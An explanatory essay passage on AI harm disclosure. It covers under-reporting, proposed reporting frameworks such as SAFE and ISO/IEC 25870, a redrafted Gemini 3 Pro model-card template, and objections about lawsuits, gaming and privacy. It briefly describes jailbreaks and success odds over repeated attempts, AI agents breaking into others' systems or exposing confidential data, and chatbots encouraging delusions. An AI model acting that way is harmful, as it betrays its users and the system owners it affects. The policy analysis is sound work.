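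It is hard to establish that a medicine caused a harm too, so the FDA accepts reports of suspected side effects. Its system works as well as it does because a patient with a strange rash usually sees a doctor, who asks what the patient is taking. No one routinely asks a person in a mental health crisis which chatbots they use. The chatbot company has the conversations but usually doesn't learn what happened to the user afterwards, and the family or hospital that does know may never see the conversations. AI harms are therefore likely to be under-reported at least as much as side effects are.

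Diffuse harm also has no group like a factory's neighbors who can complain about it. If a hiring model slightly favors some applicants over others, thousands of people may each lose a small chance of a job without knowing a model was involved. They can't choose a different model, so even a clear bias score wouldn't help them unless the employer or a regulator acted on it.

Delay also weakens comparisons. An AI company can compare two versions of a chatbot within days with an A/B test. To learn whether the chatbot makes teenagers lonelier over three years, the company would have to keep one group on an old version or off the product for that long. By then, it would have replaced the model many times.

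These difficulties don't apply to everything AI companies do. A data center's water use, electricity use and exhaust fumes can be measured at a known site, so the methods used for factories would work with little change. Child sexual abuse images and fraud are also relatively concrete, since each case involves a particular file or message. For the most serious of these harms, though, disclosure may be the wrong remedy. Congress banned leaded gasoline instead of labeling it because labels would have protected only the children whose neighbors chose to buy the safer fuel.

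## What would a more useful report contain, and what are the objections?

Several groups have proposed better ways for AI companies to report harm. Most of the proposals are voluntary, and few would require a company to publish a rate.

### Who has proposed what

Pratt and Tanjaya deal most directly with harm from everyday use. In 2025 they asked companies to share how people use their models, signs of effects on work and the environment, incidents and rule violations, and feedback from users. For example, if a company published the share of prompts that produced sexual images of people who hadn't consented, lawmakers could judge how common the problem was and write proportionate rules. Pratt and Tanjaya also wanted governments to have blueprints for monitoring AI incidents by March 2026.

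Progress since then has been uneven. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews 13 organizations, concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But the public still doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are.

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, is about companies' formal financial and sustainability reports. It covers governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets. Some of its questions would produce useful answers, such as what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses, which include mental health advice and companionship, and what has to happen before a company tells its board or the public about a problem. However, the draft leaves the choice of metrics to each company, on the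 grounds that such metrics are at an early stage and many effects of AI are hard to express in numbers. This means a company could follow the recommendations and still publish no rate of harm.

US regulators seem unlikely to go further. In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee recommended that companies report on how they deploy AI and, where material, how it affects consumers. According to The D&O Diary (2025), the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, and Commissioner Hester Peirce signaled that they saw no need for specific guidance.

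Reuel and colleagues focus on why companies stay quiet. They suggest standard templates, safe harbors (legal protection for companies that report in good faith), and more funding and access for outside evaluators. They also propose public systems for securely reporting figures such as energy use, so that developers don't each have to build their own.

Two other proposals cover individual incidents. More than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, are drafting the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report cases in which an AI agent broke into someone else's system or exposed confidential information, along with some near misses. SAFE is about security, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusion. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is broader. Garris's *Role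 of ISO/IEC 25870* explains that the standard lists 36 facts to record about an AI incident, and that the largest group describes the harm.

### Different reports for different readers

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that no single report can serve everyone, because investors decide where to put their money, governments what rules to make, and civil society groups what to campaign about. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but is unlikely to mean much to an investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report on a regular schedule and use the same methods each year. By that standard, OpenAI should have included a date for its next estimates of distress among its users when it published the October 2025 ones.

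Both writers disclose ties to the Partnership that give them an interest in the argument. Wallace leads its work on corporate governance and risk, and Allison-Hope is a consultant who counts it among his clients. The article also discusses draft recommendations on which the Partnership is seeking feedback. But others have reached a similar view. The BAIR Responsible AI Initiative at Berkeley compares transparency to the documentation for a building, whose occupants need exit signs while its operators need blueprints.

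A table in the Partnership's draft matches eight kinds of report to six audiences. It lists system cards as a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. The six audiences do not include ordinary users or their parents.

### One sentence from Google's card, redrafted

Google DeepMind names two main risks in its Gemini 3 Pro card. The first is jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Google considers the model better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on jailbreaks but calls the problem unsolved. The second is "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations".

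Both are weaknesses of the model, and a reader has to guess what harm might follow. For example, long conversations might make the model less safe, less accurate or just forgetful. The card lists safeguards, such as filtering the training data, but doesn't connect any of them to either weakness. It reports its safety scores as changes from the previous model. Google also writes that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, so it has a threshold for at least one everyday harm, but it published neither the threshold nor the result.

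The table lists what Google would have to add for three kinds of reader. Some fields, such as the severity of the harm and the people affected, follow what CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends for incident reports.

| Field | Parent | Business customer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | What a child might see or be told | Which of Google's six content rules the model breaks more often, and whether accuracy also falls | The same, and which users are most at risk |
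| Conditions | How long a chat lasts before answers get worse | Failure rates by length of conversation and by language | The test method, and the longest conversation tested |
| Frequency | Bad answers in every 1,000 long chats | Separate rates for jailbreak attempts and ordinary long chats, with margins of error | The same, plus estimates from real use |
| Product | The Gemini app on a child's account | The API, with and without Google's filters | Every product that uses the model |
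| Comparison | Whether the last version was safer | Actual rates for both models on the same test | Rates over several releases, and the launch threshold |
| Response | Which setting to turn on, and where to report a problem | Which filters to use, and when to start a new session | What Google changed, when, and with what result |
| Checking | Who outside Google confirmed the figures | Sample prompts to rerun | Access to the records |

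For a business customer, the disclosure about long conversations might then read as follows.

> *In this template, the letters stand for figures that Google would have to supply:* "On the API without filters, Gemini 3 Pro broke our rule on dangerous content in A percent of first answers and B percent of answers after 50 messages (C test conversations, margin of error D points). Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates on the same test were E and F percent. Our filters reduce Gemini 3 Pro's rate after 50 messages from B to G percent. We would have delayed the release if B had been above H. Apps that allow long chats should turn the filters on and start a new session after J messages."

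This takes less than half a page, and a company building a tutoring app could use it the same day. Parents need only a sentence or two of it, preferably on the screen where they set up a child's account, since few of them will open a model card.

The word "possible" suggests that Google may not have measured the decline precisely. If it hasn't, it could say so, and customers would know to run their own tests. Measuring the decline is feasible, because Anthropic already publishes separate child safety results for single messages and long conversations.

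A jailbreak rate should also come with the number of attempts allowed. If a model resists 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through. A school and a bank might expect people to try very different numbers of times, so Google should give the rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

### Bad headlines and lawsuits

Companies have reason to fear that their own research will be used against them. In March 2026, Meta lost two trials in a week. Northeastern Global News reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $375 million after a jury found that it had misled users about safety, and that a California jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million over claims that they had intentionally addicted a young woman. Meta's internal research was part of the evidence. Vanian (2026) writes in *Meta's court losses spell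 potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that researchers' work "can become a liability". The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a growing concern that companies will do less research of this kind.

But the plaintiffs used the research to argue that Meta's public image didn't match what it knew. A company that publishes its findings is less exposed to that accusation, though people can still sue it over the harm itself. Withholding research also doesn't keep outside evidence out of court. The New Mexico trial drew on work by an outside researcher, Laura Edelson, as well. Publishing nothing can bring bad headlines too. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Fortune (2025) reported it as an apparent broken promise.

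OpenAI has published more than its rivals about users in distress, and eight US states are now suing it, partly over how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable people, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026). It's hard to know whether this openness made a lawsuit more likely, because ChatGPT's huge number of users also makes OpenAI an obvious target.

The more serious danger is that companies will stop looking for harm so that they have nothing to publish or hand over in a lawsuit. The safe harbors that Reuel and colleagues propose could help. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. A narrow safe harbor could prevent plaintiffs from treating a published estimate as an admission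 of fault, while leaving them free to sue over an injury. Requiring every large company to publish the same figure would also help. OpenAI's estimate made headlines about ChatGPT alone partly because no rival had published a comparable one.

### Gaming the figures and helping offenders

Any fixed measure gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of the product, as some factories did with their pollution reports. Reuel and colleagues worry that drawing attention to gaps in reporting could encourage superficial compliance.

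Data breach laws show that a reporting rule can do some good even when companies partly evade it, and that lawmakers can improve it. Wei and Heim describe a study of US states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting rules. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. The same study found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent.

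A more useful report would also present measures in pairs, as Anthropic does with harmful answers and needless refusals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, so companies could pair measures of safety and accuracy too.

The worry about helping offenders applies to much less of the missing information. Wei and Heim distinguish flaws that attackers can exploit, which are risky to describe in detail, from safety hazards, which companies must share if others are to learn from them. Google could publish how often jailbreaks succeed without publishing any that work. For more sensitive cases, companies could follow SAFE's timetable, under which members would send a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and report on repairs within 90 days. The delay would give a company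 time to fix the flaw before others read about it.

### Private conversations and uncertain causes

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their families, so they may object to a company studying what they write. Most of the useful figures are totals, though, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some. The Partnership concludes in its 2026 progress report that companies can track the use of their own services without compromising privacy.

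Harm is harder to study when a model runs inside another company's app. Pratt and Tanjaya note that the app's developer may have the conversations but be unable to share them because of privacy rules or contracts. Privacy also limits what researchers can learn about outcomes. To find out whether a distressed user recovered, they would have to contact that person, which they should do only with consent. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest tools that let users agree to share their data for research. Volunteers may differ from other users, but researchers could at least follow them over time.

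Even with full access, it's often impossible to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide or that a model caused someone to lose their job. Pratt and Tanjaya accept that researchers may never be able to trace an effect to a particular model, and recommend tracking indicators instead. A company can also report separately how many users asked about a dangerous dose, how many got a dangerous answer, and how many are known to have come to harm. The count of users harmed will usually be incomplete, but the number who got a dangerous answer is enough to justify a fix.

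This is one reason to count near misses, such as a user who gets a dangerous dose from a chatbot but checks with a pharmacist before taking it. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a system that records only proven injuries will miss most of the warnings. Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many sources, as the US does for pesticides, where poison control centers, doctors and farm workers contribute. For chatbots, that could mean asking crisis lines and emergency rooms to record when a caller or patient mentions one.

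### Small developers and long reports

A large company can spread the cost of a harm report over hundreds of millions of users, while a startup may have to take an engineer off other work. Reuel and colleagues warn that new requirements could burden small developers and organizations in the Global South most. Partnership on AI recommends scaling disclosures to a company's size and its exposure to AI.

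However, size is an imperfect guide to danger. A companion app with 50,000 lonely users could do more harm than a coding tool with 5 million. A short compulsory form for small companies with high-risk products would be better than exempting them. It might include only the number of users, the number of serious complaints, and the number of complaints the company resolved.

The objection about length is the easiest to sympathize with, since system cards can run to hundreds of pages. The Partnership tells companies to leave out anything that isn't material, even if a reporting standard includes it, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters. That is sensible as long as companies don't treat an embarrassing bias result as immaterial because investors wouldn't care about it. The draft addresses this risk by counting information that matters to civil society and governments as material,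 but companies still decide what meets that definition.

### What auditors, confidential reports and shared definitions could fix

Three reforms come up repeatedly in these debates. The table gives a rough judgment of how far each would meet the seven objections.

| Objection | Outside auditing | Confidential reports to officials | Shared definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines and lawsuits | Little help | Helps, if courts can't obtain the reports | Some help, by making rivals' figures comparable |
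| Gaming | Helps, if the auditor chooses what to check | Little help | Closes loopholes, but fixes the target |
| Helping offenders | Helps, since auditors can check details that stay secret | Helps | No help |
| Privacy | Some help, under strict rules on access | Some help, though users may not want officials reading their chats | No help |
| Unproven causes | No help | Some help, by bringing similar cases together | Some help, by letting researchers combine data |
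| Cost to small developers | Makes it worse | Adds a little | Helps |
| Length | Some help, since method details can go to the auditor | Some help, since detail can go to officials | Helps, since companies can explain less |

Confidential reporting has the most mixed record. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems are usually designed either to learn from mistakes or to hold someone responsible, and rarely do both, because people won't volunteer information that could get them fined. US aviation solved this by having voluntary reports go to NASA, which has no power over airlines. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than 2 million of them since 1975. When the railroads copied the system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

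AI may turn out more like rail than aviation. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and Wei and Heim doubt they would cooperate as airlines have. An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's model, but SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that report, and such protection was a large part of why pilots and airlines trusted NASA. Even a successful confidential system would leave parents and customers uninformed. Partnership on AI makes this objection to recent laws and voluntary commitments, arguing that private disclosure can't build public trust by itself.

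Agreeing on shared definitions is the least controversial of the three reforms, but it is slow. The target date for the ISO/IEC 25870 standard is October 2027. The current draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", so it would include near misses. But Garris makes clear that the standard won't settle who must report an incident, when, or to whom. Its focus on events also makes it a poor fit for harms that develop gradually, such as dependence on a chatbot.
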